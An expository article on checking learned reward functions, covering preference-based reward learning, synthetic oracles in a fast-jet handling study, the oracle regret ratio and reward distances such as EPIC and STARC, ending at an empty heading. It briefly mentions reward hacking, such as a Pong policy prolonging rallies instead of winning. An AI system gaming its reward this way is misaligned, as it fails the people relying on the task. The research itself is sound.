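# Evaluating learned reward functions with domain experts and with synthetic oracles

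## What is a learned reward function, and why is it hard to check?

A learned reward function, or reward model, scores the behaviour of an automatic controller. Engineers fit it to human judgements instead of writing it by hand. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a controller learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. The score stands in for what people want from the task, so a controller trained on a wrong score learns to do the wrong thing. That can injure or kill people when the controller flies a plane, directs air traffic, drives a car or sets drug doses, so engineers need to check the reward function before they rely on it. They can ask people qualified in the task, who are scarce and do not always agree, or write a program, called a synthetic oracle, that answers in their place.

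### The control loop

At each step of a control task, the controller receives a description of the situation (the state) and issues a command (the action). The situation then changes, and a reward function assigns a number (the reward) to what has just happened. For example, in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a controller that flies a 220-gram drone through vertical loops. The state consists of the drone's position, velocity, orientation, rate of rotation and previous command, and each action sets a total thrust and three turning rates.

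A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions from all or part of a run, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it. Many methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ just below 1. With the drone's γ of 0.995, a reward 200 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The policy is the rule the controller uses to pick an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase its expected return, and takes the rewards as given.

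### Learning the reward from comparisons

Engineers normally write the reward function as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead learned it from human preferences, using a method that most later work follows. The current policy, initially random, runs in a simulator and produces trajectories. The researchers cut these into clips of one to two seconds and show them in pairs to a person, who marks one clip as better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. Each usable judgement is a preference label. The researchers then fit a neural network, which maps each observation and action to a reward, so that preferred clips get higher total reward. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on these rewards, and the process repeats with trajectories from the new policy.

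Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. They kept collecting comparisons during training because the policy gets into situations that the early clips never contained, and a reward fitted only to those clips has no basis for scoring them. When they gathered all the labels at the start, a policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so rallies went on without end. This is a mild case of reward hacking, in which behaviour scores high on the reward in use but fails to do what people wanted.

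Fitting a reward to choices takes a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two returns into the probability that a person prefers the first trajectory. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with a gap in points giving the odds of a win. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, a study of fast-jet manoeuvres, use a version with a temperature β. With G for the return of a trajectory, it amounts to:

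P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B)) / β))

The temperature β determines how often the judge makes mistakes. Suppose run A has a return of 12 and run B has a return of 10. At β = 1, the exponent is −2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and the judge prefers A with probability 1/1.135, or about 0.88. At β = 4, the exponent is −0.5 and the probability falls to about 0.62. As β approaches zero, the probability that the judge picks the run with the higher return approaches 1.

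Fitting then means lowering the sum of −log P over all labels, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. At β = 1, a label in favour of A adds 0.13 to the sum and a label in favour of B adds 2.13, so labels that contradict the current reward have the most influence on how it changes. A tie counts as half a label for each side. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, however large the gap in reward. This lowers the predicted probability of choosing A from 0.88 to 0.84 and keeps any prediction below 0.95.

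Doubling every reward and the temperature together leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the size of a learned reward means nothing in itself. Each label applies to a whole clip, whereas the reward applies to a single step, and the label doesn't show which steps earned it. A learned reward can therefore predict people's choices between clips well and still assign the wrong values to individual steps. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) traces poor policies to training the reward on clips and then relying on its step-by-step estimates.

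The method has changed little. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) alternates between reward and policy in the same way for a simulated robot arm and still uses the Bradley–Terry model for pairs. But its labels come from a vision-language model, a neural network that handles both images and text.

### Why people learn rewards at all

For some tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward function. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg, where the reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings. Rewards for skilled work are even harder to specify, because much of the skill is tacit. Bewley and colleagues write that experts "know good handling when they see it" but cannot always explain why. Experts may agree that chasing another aircraft calls for both a quick response and smooth flying, but define or weigh the two differently.

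The person who knows the task often doesn't write the reward function. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) describes a division of labour in which a domain expert states preferences and constraints, and a reinforcement-learning practitioner turns them into a function. The expert typically lacks the training to write the function and so may struggle to spot mistakes in it.

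Merk and colleagues compared a carefully hand-written reward formula with human judgement. The formula rewards speed along a circle and penalises jerky commands and straying from the plane of the loop. One annotator compared pairs of clips, and in the 924 comparisons without a tie, the formula scored the annotator's preferred clip higher only 60.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The annotator had designed the formula, so unfamiliarity with the task cannot explain the gap. Merk and colleagues blame the formula, arguing that observers judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness and timing, and that these qualities are hard to express step by step. This is plausible, but they used a single annotator and reported no test of that person's consistency, so some of the disagreement may come from inconsistency in the annotator's choices.

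### One set of judgements, many rewards

Learning a reward function from judgements avoids the need to write a formula for it, but several functions can fit the same judgements equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can happen even with unlimited data. How much ambiguity remains depends on what the judges compare and what kinds of errors they make.

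*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes how adding a constant to a reward function can change which policy is best. In a landing task with a reward of −1 per step until touchdown, the best policy lands quickly. Adding 2 to the reward at every step makes it +1, and the best policy then stays in the air as long as it can. But the returns of two 25-step clips both rise by 50, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between them, so no number of such comparisons would distinguish the two reward functions.

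Comparisons can also fail to show how bad an outcome is. In a toy driving task from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats staying parked. If a crash returns −500 instead, the order of the three outcomes is the same, but the policy's expected return falls to −41 and staying parked is better. A judge who compares single trips and never errs would give identical labels in both cases. Skalse and colleagues point out that a judge whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry model reveals more, because the frequency of the errors shows the size of the gap between outcomes. That result needs unlimited data and errors of exactly the assumed form, and they doubt that real people meet such assumptions.

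The ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same behaviour, but rewards that do so in the simulator can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. As long as the controller can reach A, nobody will notice the error. If the way to A is blocked, the controller goes to C, the state the user likes least.

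### Judging the reward and judging the policy

Researchers usually check a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does, which Gleave and colleagues call the rollout method. This can make a sound reward look bad if the training algorithm fails to find a good policy for it. It can also miss faults in the reward that the test conditions don't expose.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found a fault of the second sort by examining the reward itself. The task was to steer to a goal square on a small grid. They had fitted the reward network directly to the correct values, which is easier than fitting it to comparisons. When they fed the network hand-made scenes, it gave reward whenever no goal square was visible, rather than when the controller stood on one. In ordinary runs the two coincide, because the controller covers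 the goal on arrival. Policies trained on this reward did almost as well as policies trained on the correct one, even after the researchers added a second goal. But if the grid had held an object that erased the goals, the learned reward would have led the controller straight to it.

In the same experiment, the network's outputs were badly wrong when the grid had two goals, but the policy was fine. Someone who checks only the reward may therefore raise alarms over errors that make no difference to behaviour. Checking only the policy is also risky, because it may miss errors that would show up if conditions changed.

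An evaluator can also either supply the labels that train the reward or judge the result, and papers often call both "human feedback" without separating them. In the benchmark tests of Christiano and colleagues, people supplied labels, while the benchmark's own score measured the policy's performance. In the drone study, one person labelled the clips and then picked the version of the policy to fly. That is a sensible way to build a drone that satisfies that person, but it is weak evidence that the drone would satisfy other observers. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), experts judged the finished product. Instructors from the training college of NATS, the British air traffic control company, graded two automatic controllers, one built on rules and one on an optimisation algorithm, much as they would grade trainees. Neither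 controller had a reward learned from preference labels, so the study provides evidence about how experts assess behaviour but not about how well they label.

### Who the evaluators are

Here, a domain expert is a person qualified to do the task or to assess it, such as a pilot, a clinician or one of those instructors. Papers use the word "expert" more loosely. The 14 "robotics experts" in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) designed rewards for a simplified driving task, but their expertise was in robotics, not in teaching or examining drivers.

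Crowd workers are paid to judge without any such qualification. The contractors who labelled clips for Christiano and colleagues received one or two sentences of description per task and typically answered a query in three to five seconds. That may be enough for judging whether a simulated robot is walking, but each air traffic exercise lasts thirty minutes, and the instructor has to recognise, among other things, whether aircraft would stay apart if the controller issued no further instructions. For two of the robot tasks, one of the paper's authors gave the labels because time was short. Authors should be treated as a separate group because they know the method in a way that experts and contractors don't.

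A synthetic oracle is a program that gives judgements in place of a person. Usually it computes the returns of two trajectories under a hand-written reward function and picks the one with the higher return. It gives judgements immediately, as often as needed, and can use quantities that a viewer can't see. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large motor torques from their robot tasks because a person watching a video cannot see torque. The vision-language model in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* is a less common type of oracle, whose answers don't come from a written formula.

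In an experiment with an ordinary oracle, researchers treat the hand-written function as the true reward. They can train a policy on the oracle's labels and compute exactly how much return it earns under that function. They can't do this with a real expert, who provides no such function. Bewley and colleagues, who used oracles throughout, note that most of their measures would be undefined for human judges because the true reward is unknown. Michaud and colleagues point out that reward learning is useful precisely where nobody can write the true reward down, so comparing a learned reward with a true one gives little insight into how accurate the learned one is in real use.

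Researchers who work with people therefore use substitute measures. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* could not compute regret, the return a policy loses compared with the best possible one, so it counted violations of seven criteria, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping. This count misses any fault the criteria don't cover. Muslimani and colleagues ask a person to rank trajectories and check whether the reward gives the same order, so the person's ranking is the standard even where it is wrong. Carvell and colleagues consider good practice in air traffic control too hard to turn into numbers. The marking scheme there has no absolute standard for a pass, and a certified assessor decides after reading the instructors' written reports.

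## How does an evaluation with a synthetic oracle work?

In their study of fast-jet handling, Bewley and colleagues used hand-written reward functions as synthetic oracles, both to label flights and to grade the controllers trained on those labels. They published the oracles' formulas in full and used an interpretable reward model, so readers can check which parts of each oracle the learned reward captured.

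### Why the study had no pilots

The long-term aim was to capture pilots' handling skill in software, for use in planning exercises, training and the testing of other systems. The experiments had the narrower aim of finding out whether a readable set of rules could serve as a reward function about as well as a neural network.

That comparison takes many labels. Bewley and colleagues tried three kinds of reward model on three tasks and ran each combination ten times, with 1,000 comparisons per run. Each run produced its own flights, which needed their own labels, for a total of 90,000 comparisons, not counting the tests with faulty oracles. Merk and colleagues needed 4 hours and 43 minutes to collect 1,000 labels from their one annotator, including the time the drone controller spent training. At that rate, 90,000 labels would take about 425 hours.

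Bewley and colleagues expected collecting data from pilots and other aviation experts to be costly and logistically complex, so they used oracles for what they call a proof of concept. With an oracle, they also knew the right answer, so they could express each result as a number.

### Three tasks and thirty features

The controller flies one jet relative to a second aircraft, the reference jet, and sets pitch, roll, yaw and thrust about once a second. In the Follow task, the reference jet flies straight and level, and the controller's jet starts heading the opposite way. The controller has to turn round, join the reference jet's path and stay on it. In Chase, the reference jet manoeuvres at random, and the controller has to keep it in view at a suitable distance without dropping below a safe altitude. Both tasks last 20 steps, or about 20 seconds. In Land, the reference jet marks the ideal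 touchdown position on a runway. The controller starts from a random height, attitude and sideways offset and has up to 25 steps to approach.

In *Reward Learning with Trees*, a preprint of the same work, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) do not claim that the simulator is realistic. It uses simplified physics with gravity and air resistance.

The full record of one step contains 78 numbers, covering the state before, the action and the state after. Bewley and colleagues reduced this to 30 features after consulting engineers with experience of aerospace simulation and control. The features include the distance between the jets, altitude, roll angle, g-force and the change in thrust. The learned reward takes only these features as input, so it cannot account for anything they leave out. Because the advice came from engineers, the features may omit things that pilots pay attention to.

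### The oracle for Chase

For each step of Chase, the oracle's reward function is:

reward = −( |distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × |roll| + 100 if altitude is below 50 )

Everything inside the brackets is a penalty, so the best possible reward is zero. The first term grows as the distance to the reference jet moves away from 20 in either direction. Line-of-sight error is the angle between the direction the controller's jet is pointing and the direction to the reference jet. The roll term penalises tilting the wings away from level. The last term adds a penalty of 100 for every step below the safe altitude.

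Suppose the reference jet is 30 units away, the line-of-sight error is 0.2, the roll is 0.4 and the altitude is 60. The penalties are 10, 2, 2 and 0, and the reward is −14. At an altitude of 45, with everything else the same, the reward is −114.

The weights imply trade-offs that an expert might reject. One second below the safe altitude carries a penalty of 100, the same as flying 5 units too far away for all 20 steps. An instructor might treat any drop below that altitude as a failure. The formula also does little to encourage smooth flying, although Bewley and colleagues name smoothness as one of the two qualities experts would weigh in this task. G-force and rates of rotation were among the 30 features, but only the Land oracle uses them.

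The other two formulas differ greatly in complexity. The Follow formula is a weighted sum of three features: distance, closing speed and the difference in tilt between the jets. The Land formula combines 13 features and includes four penalties that switch on at a threshold, such as a penalty for touching the ground before the runway. Bewley and colleagues describe all three formulas as choices among many equally reasonable alternatives.

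### From labels to a reward

Each run begins with no labels. The controller makes a flight, the oracle compares it with about five earlier flights picked at random, and the program refits the reward function to all the labels so far. The controller then uses the new reward function for its next flight. After 200 flights the oracle has given 1,000 labels, which cover about 5% of the 19,900 possible pairs. In the main experiments the Bradley–Terry temperature was zero, so the oracle made no mistakes, and it broke ties at random.

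The controller plans its actions using a model of how the aircraft moves, which the researchers fitted beforehand to 100,000 steps of random flying. At each step it searches for a sequence of ten actions that scores well under the current reward, carries out the first and plans again. In the preprint, Bewley and colleagues also tried a common learning algorithm that has no such model. On Follow, it needed about 250 times as many flights to do as well, and a run took nine hours instead of an hour or less. A human judge would have spent most of that time waiting for the next batch of comparisons.

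The study compared two types of reward function. The standard type is a neural network, here with three layers of 256 units. The other is a reward tree, a hierarchy of yes-or-no rules such as "is the altitude below 50?". The answers for a given step lead to one of the tree's leaves (end points), and every step that reaches the same leaf gets the same reward.

To set those rewards, the program first gives each flight an overall score that fits the labels. It then divides the score evenly among the flight's steps and averages the step values within each leaf. For example, a 20-step flight with a score of −40 contributes −2 per step, and a 20-step flight with a score of −200 contributes −10. A leaf that holds three steps from the first flight and one from the second gets a reward of (3 × −2 − 10) / 4 = −4.

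Bewley and colleagues grew the trees in two ways. One method adds the rule that results in the fewest wrongly predicted labels (the label-based tree). Their older method adds the rule that makes the flight scores within each leaf most similar (the variance-based tree).

### The oracle regret ratio

The main result of each run is the oracle regret ratio. It compares three controllers by their average return under the oracle's function. One uses that function directly, one uses the learned reward, and one acts at random:

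ratio = (direct return − learned-reward return) / (direct return − random return)

Suppose the direct controller scores −100, the learned-reward controller −112 and the random controller −400. The learned-reward controller scores 12 below the direct controller, and the random controller scores 300 below it, so the ratio is 12/300 = 0.04. A ratio of 0 means the learned reward worked as well as the oracle's own function, and a ratio of 1 means it worked no better than random flying.

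Bewley and colleagues report the median of the ten runs and, in brackets here, the best run:

| Task | Neural network | Label-based tree | Variance-based tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

The neural networks came close to the direct controller on every task. The label-based trees did somewhat worse than the networks, and the variance-based trees had the highest median ratio on all three tasks.

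A negative ratio means that the controller with the learned reward got a higher return, as measured by the oracle, than the controller with the oracle's function. With the returns in the example above, the median of −0.030 for networks on Chase would correspond to a return of −91 with the learned reward and −100 with the oracle's function. This can happen because the direct controller looks only ten steps ahead and tries a limited number of action sequences, so it can miss the best flight. A learned reward may guide the search better, for instance by penalising the controller as soon as it starts to fall behind the other jet. Bewley and colleagues offer this kind of explanation but did not test it. With only ten runs and values so close to zero, chance may account for part of the effect.

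The regret ratio has a practical advantage over simpler measures because adding a constant to every return doesn't change it. Merk and colleagues, for example, report their drone controller's return as a share of the return of a controller trained directly on the hand-written formula. With oracle labels, this share was 382.4/432.4, or 88.4%. Adding 100 to both returns would raise it to 90.6%, although the flying would be the same. The share would also be hard to interpret for Chase, where returns are never positive.

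But the size of the regret ratio depends on how badly the random controller does. If that controller had earned −1,000 in the example instead of −400, the same loss of 12 would give a ratio of about 0.013. Random flying did very poorly on all three tasks, so even a small ratio may reflect a difference that matters. The best label-based tree on Chase had a ratio of −0.011, yet its controller dropped below the safe altitude in 8 of 500 flights. The ratio can also differ when the flights barely do. On Follow, the best label-based tree had a worse ratio than the best network, but when Bewley and colleagues plotted 500 flights from each, the two sets looked almost the same.

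### Oracles that make mistakes

Bewley and colleagues acknowledge that an infallible oracle is a poor imitation of a person, so they repeated the experiments with two kinds of faulty oracle, running each case five times.

The noisy oracle sometimes picks the worse flight. The researchers set its Bradley–Terry temperature to give particular error rates on a separate set of flights. Performance on all three tasks stayed good until the error rate reached about 20%. The short-sighted oracle gives less weight to the early part of a flight when it adds up the rewards. If each step counted 0.9 times as much as the next, for example, the first of 20 steps would count about 14% as much as the last. Both networks and trees still performed well with this oracle. Using only a quarter of the labels or a quarter of the flights also caused no major drop in performance for either.

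The noise test only partly supports Bewley and colleagues' view that these results are promising for work with real people, because the oracle's errors are mild. Under the Bradley–Terry model, most errors occur between flights of similar quality. At a temperature of 10, the oracle picks the worse of two flights 38% of the time if their returns differ by 5. If they differ by 100, the penalty for one step below the safe altitude, it does so about once in 22,000 comparisons. The learning method also assumes errors of this form.

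People can also disagree with a formula consistently. Merk and colleagues' annotator disagreed with the hand-written formula at about twice the error rate tolerated in the jet experiments. If those disagreements reflect a different idea of good flying, they are not random errors. A method that learns from the annotator should then reproduce them, and would score worse against the formula as a result.

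### Reading the tree

When the learned reward is a tree, researchers can compare its rules with the oracle's formula to see which parts of the oracle's function it has captured, which a regret ratio doesn't show. Bewley and colleagues did this for the best label-based tree for Chase, which has 17 leaves.

The tree uses all four features in the formula, mostly in the right direction. It splits on altitude at 50, exactly where the oracle's penalty begins, and assigns a low reward below that. The researchers could trace this low reward to the labels behind it. The low-altitude leaf holds 30 steps from four flights. In 49 comparisons, the oracle judged a flight that entered this leaf against one that visited the neighbouring leaf above the limit, and it always preferred the flight that stayed out of the low-altitude leaf.

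The tree did not capture the ideal distance of 20. The lowest distance in any of its rules is 43.3, so its distance rules cannot distinguish a jet 20 units behind the other from one 40 units behind or one about to hit it. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the labels contained too few comparisons to reveal the difference, and that choosing the pairs more carefully might help. This gap did not show up in the tree's regret ratio, which was slightly better than zero.

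They also found one leaf whose reward was too high. It covers cases where the other jet is more than 73 units away, and it contains a single step from the eighth-best flight of the run. Because the method spreads a flight's score evenly over its steps, a poor step in a good flight gets a high reward. The researchers could trace the error to that flight and step, which would have been hard to do from the network's or the tree's output alone.

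The same rules can explain the score of a single flight. In one example, the reward rises over the first 16 steps as the jet closes in, then falls sharply when it drops below an altitude of 50. Bewley and colleagues think such an explanation could help a trainee pilot, but they didn't test this with any trainees.

A person can find faults in a reward tree by reading it, without an oracle. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, had introduced reward trees on four simpler tasks, including driving a simulated car to a goal. They fitted one tree for this task to people's survey answers, and the car often made no attempt to reach the goal. Some of the tree's rules rewarded the car for facing away from the goal and penalised it for leaving a narrow corridor, which is clearly wrong even without a formula to compare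 them with. The missing distance in Chase is harder to spot without a formula, although a pilot who read the tree might notice that it has no rule about getting too close.

### What the design leaves out

In the jet study, the oracles used only information that the 30 features supply, and they judged a flight by adding up scores for its steps, as the learner assumed. Bewley and colleagues say that this made ideal learning possible in principle. The task was still a real test, because in Chase the learner had to work out which 4 of the 30 features mattered. But a pilot may judge by something the features leave out, or by the timing of a whole manoeuvre, and then no amount of data would let the learner reproduce the judgement exactly.

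Bewley and colleagues also spent several hours adjusting the oracles' formulas until the resulting flights looked reasonable to them. This was sensible, since a bad formula would have made the results meaningless, but it means that they tested the method only on reward functions that this controller could turn into decent flying. An expert's preferences might not meet that condition. Bewley and colleagues regard the difficulty and apparent arbitrariness of adjusting formulas by hand as the reason to learn rewards from people.

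The most serious limitation is that the same function produces the labels and scores the result. If the researchers had forgotten the altitude penalty in Chase, the oracle's labels would not have penalised low flying, and neither would the learned reward. The final score would have used the same incomplete formula, so the regret ratio could still have been close to zero for a controller that flew dangerously low. The ratio measures how well a method recovers the function behind the labels, but not whether that function describes good flying, which in this study depended on the researchers' own judgement.

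The oracle also shaped the test data. To compare the learned rewards with the oracle's directly, without going through a controller, the researchers needed flights of mixed quality. According to the preprint, they made 200 for each task by running the planner on the oracle's reward function and varying how thoroughly it searched. The poor flights are mostly failed attempts to do what the oracle rewards. A flight that scores well under a learned reward for some unexpected reason might look quite different, and the test set could easily contain no flights like it.

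The choice of the best run also depends on the oracle. For the plots of 500 flights, the researchers used the run with the best regret ratio out of ten. A team working with real pilots would have to ask the pilots to choose.

The design is therefore better at showing that a method is weak than that it is strong. If a method fails with a judge that never errs and uses only features the method can represent, it is unlikely to succeed with pilots. The comparison between the two kinds of tree is useful in this way, since the older kind had a higher median ratio on all three tasks, under three very different formulas.

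The comparison between trees and networks is less conclusive, because the gap between them depends on the oracle. The gap was 0.120 on Follow, 0.070 on Chase and 0.036 on Land, so it shrank as the oracle's formula became more complex. This trend is plausible, because a tree gives the same reward throughout each leaf, so it can only approximate a smooth slope with a series of steps. Bewley and colleagues say that further experiments would have to confirm the trend, and three tasks that differ in many other ways are weak evidence. If the trend is real, the choice between a tree and a network depends on what pilots' judgements are like, which cannot be learned from experiments with an oracle.

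The earlier work by Bewley and Lecue shows that a method that works with an oracle may not work with people. With an oracle's labels, their method matched a controller trained on the true reward in two of the four tasks and did slightly worse in the other two. They then collected labels for the same recorded trajectories from 62 survey participants. With these labels, the method again did well in two tasks, but it did not in the other two, a maze and the car. In the maze, the controller got most of the way to the goal and then had no incentive to continue, because the learned reward was high across the whole upper third of the maze.

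Bewley and Lecue blame the recorded trajectories, in which most attempts that reached the upper third went on to the goal. As a result, the method could not identify which part of the trip had led to the approval, a problem known as causal confusion. The oracle experiment had used the same recordings without serious trouble, so it gave little warning. The participants were not experts in these tasks the way a pilot is an expert in flying, and experts might have given more useful labels.

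### The call for real experts

In the 2022 preprint, Bewley and colleagues said they intended to test the method with real human preferences in aircraft handling. The 2023 paper also calls for studies with domain experts, and adds that any realistic project would involve several experts with different knowledge. It proposes fitting a separate tree to each expert and comparing the rules, which could reveal biases and inconsistencies and might even help train the experts. Bewley's doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents* (degree awarded January 2024), includes the aircraft work and still lists thorough user evaluations in real-world domains as future work.

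Other flight researchers have postponed the same step. *Pilot Performance modeling via observer-based inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a method for inferring a pilot's goals from how they fly a quadcopter. The "pilot" in the experiments was a standard optimal controller, a program that minimises a weighted cost. The method recovered a cost equivalent to the controller's, but it assumes that human pilots behave like this kind of controller. The authors say only experiments with human pilots can establish whether they do.

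Merk and colleagues came closer in their 2025 drone study by using a person's labels, but they left it to future work to test whether independent judges would agree. No known study repeats the fast-jet experiments with pilots as the judges, though one may exist.

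## Which measures show how good a learned reward is?

To compute the oracle regret ratio, researchers need a true reward and a policy trained on the learned reward. Some alternatives compare the learned reward directly with the true reward, without training a policy, which suits experiments with an oracle. Others compare the learned reward with human judgements, so they also work with experts.

### Why comparing the numbers fails

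Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that the sum of squared differences between two reward functions can have little to do with behaviour. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 can make this sum very large, but every policy keeps its rank. Conversely, a function that is 0.001 times the true reward is almost equal numerically to one that is −0.001 times it, yet the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

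Potential-based shaping also changes the reward values without changing which policy is best. Engineers use it to give a learner hints. They choose a potential Φ, a rough estimate of how promising each state is, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′. Over an endless run these additions cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state. If Φ is minus the distance to the runway in kilometres and every flight starts 10 km out, shaping raises every flight's return by 10, so the ranking of flights stays the same.

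Moving reward between the chance outcomes of an action also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, as long as the average reward stays the same. If a gust carries a drone left or right with equal probability, rewards of 0 and 10 for the two outcomes give the same ranking as 5 and 5. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when some combination of scaling, shaping and this kind of redistribution turns one into the other.

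In research on robots that learn from their users, the reward is usually a weighted sum of features, and researchers often compare the learned weights with the true ones. A common score, called alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, so a perfect match scores 1. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, show that this score can mislead, because two estimates with the same alignment can lead to paths of different value to the user. In their example, a simulated user gives path length and jerkiness weights of 0.5 each. Estimates of 0.4 and 0.6, and of 0.6 and 0.4, both have an alignment of 0.98. On one route, the first estimate leads to a path worth −5.92 to the user and the second to a path worth −6.36, while the best path is worth −5.84. When the goal moves, the second estimate does better, with a path worth −3.39, the best possible, compared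 with −3.56 for the first.

A small change in the weights may send the robot round the other side of an obstacle, while a large change may have no effect. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that the loss of reward can be arbitrarily large unless the alignment is perfect. In three simulated robot tasks, the correlation between alignment and the reward collected averaged only 0.41 to 0.45.

They also criticise scores based on the reward that a policy collects, because a good result in one setting may not carry over to another. The correlation between training and test settings averaged 0.44 for a mobile robot, 0.48 for a driving task and 0.80 for a drink-serving arm. They drew the weights at random instead of learning them, so these figures don't show how often real learned rewards fail. The criticism applies equally to the oracle regret ratio, which covers only the conditions in which the researchers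 run the policy.

### How EPIC compares two rewards

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore scaling and shaping. The evaluator first rewrites each reward function in a standard, or canonical, form. For a step from s to s′ with action a, this is:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × (average reward for leaving s′) − (average reward for leaving s) − γ × (overall average reward)

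The averages cover actions and next states that the evaluator draws at random, whether or not the system could make such a move.

For example, suppose a drone can be either near its target or far from it, and the original reward is 1 for ending a step near it. An engineer adds shaping with a potential of 10 for near and 0 for far, using γ = 0.9. There is only one action, and the averages treat all four moves between these states, including staying put, as equally likely.

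| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far to near | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Near to near | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Far to far | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Near to far | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |

Under the shaped reward, leaving "far" earns 5 on average, leaving "near" earns −5, and the overall average is 0. The canonical reward for moving from far to near is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5. The original and shaped rewards have a correlation of only 0.71, but their canonical forms are identical.

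Next, the evaluator takes a sample of steps and computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every reward makes no difference. The last step converts it into a distance:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, and a correlation of −1 gives a distance of 1, but the relationship between correlation and distance is not linear. A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of √0.05, or about 0.22, and the correlation must reach 0.98 before the distance falls to 0.1.

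Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much return is lost by following the best policy for the wrong one. Skalse and colleagues, including Gleave, consider that limit uninformative because it depends on the size of the rewards over all conceivable steps, not on the range of returns that policies can achieve. If the best policy returns 100 and the worst 90, a loss of 9 is most of the 10 that could be lost, but a limit based on large rewards for steps that hardly matter could still allow it. Skalse and colleagues also prove that two rewards can rank every policy the same way and still have an EPIC distance above zero.

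### Taking account of how the system moves

EPIC's averages may include impossible moves, such as a plane jumping from the runway to cruising height in one second. In 2022 Wulfe and colleagues proposed DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which replaces the randomly drawn next states with states that the actions can lead to. DARD keeps EPIC's correlation and its conversion to a distance, but the evaluator also needs a model of how the system moves.

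Skalse and colleagues found that rewards for impossible moves still affect DARD. One of its averages covers steps from the states that can follow s to the states that can follow s′, and the system may be unable to make those steps. In their counterexample, a system cycles through three states in a fixed order, and two reward functions differ only on moves outside the cycle. No policy can collect the rewards for those moves, yet the DARD distance between the two functions is above zero. Wulfe and colleagues also gave no bound on regret for DARD.

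Skalse and colleagues propose a family of distances between rewards called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). To compare two rewards, the evaluator removes shaping and redistribution from each, divides each result by a measure of its size, and computes the distance between the two results. One way to remove shaping and redistribution is to subtract V(s) from the reward, add γV(s′), and average over the possible next states. Here V(s) is the expected return from state s under a fixed policy, which can be random.

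STARC distances come with a bound on regret. Suppose a team switches from one policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as highly. The bound is:

loss of true return ≤ U × d × (best possible true return − worst possible true return)

Here d is the STARC distance between the learned and the true reward, and U is a constant that depends on the task and the version of STARC. If U × d is 0.05 and true returns range from −400 to −100, the switch lowers the true return by at most 15. Replacing U with a different constant gives a lower bound, and for some pair of policies the loss is at least that large. So a small distance rules out a large loss, and a large distance means some switch that looks good under the learned reward would greatly lower the true return. The proofs assume a finite number of states and actions, but a plane's position and speed vary continuously.

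Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random tasks with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the version of STARC described above. STARC's gain is modest. The correlation changed more when they kept EPIC's canonical form but measured size and distance differently, falling as low as 0.052.

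Skalse and colleagues also estimated STARC distances from samples for a simulated arm that reaches for a target. A shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward with its sign reversed. The three rewards were ranked correctly, but an evaluator who saw only the 0.90 could not have known that the shaped reward was equivalent to the true one. They think the cause is sampling noise, which can only increase this kind of distance.

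### When the data cover few steps

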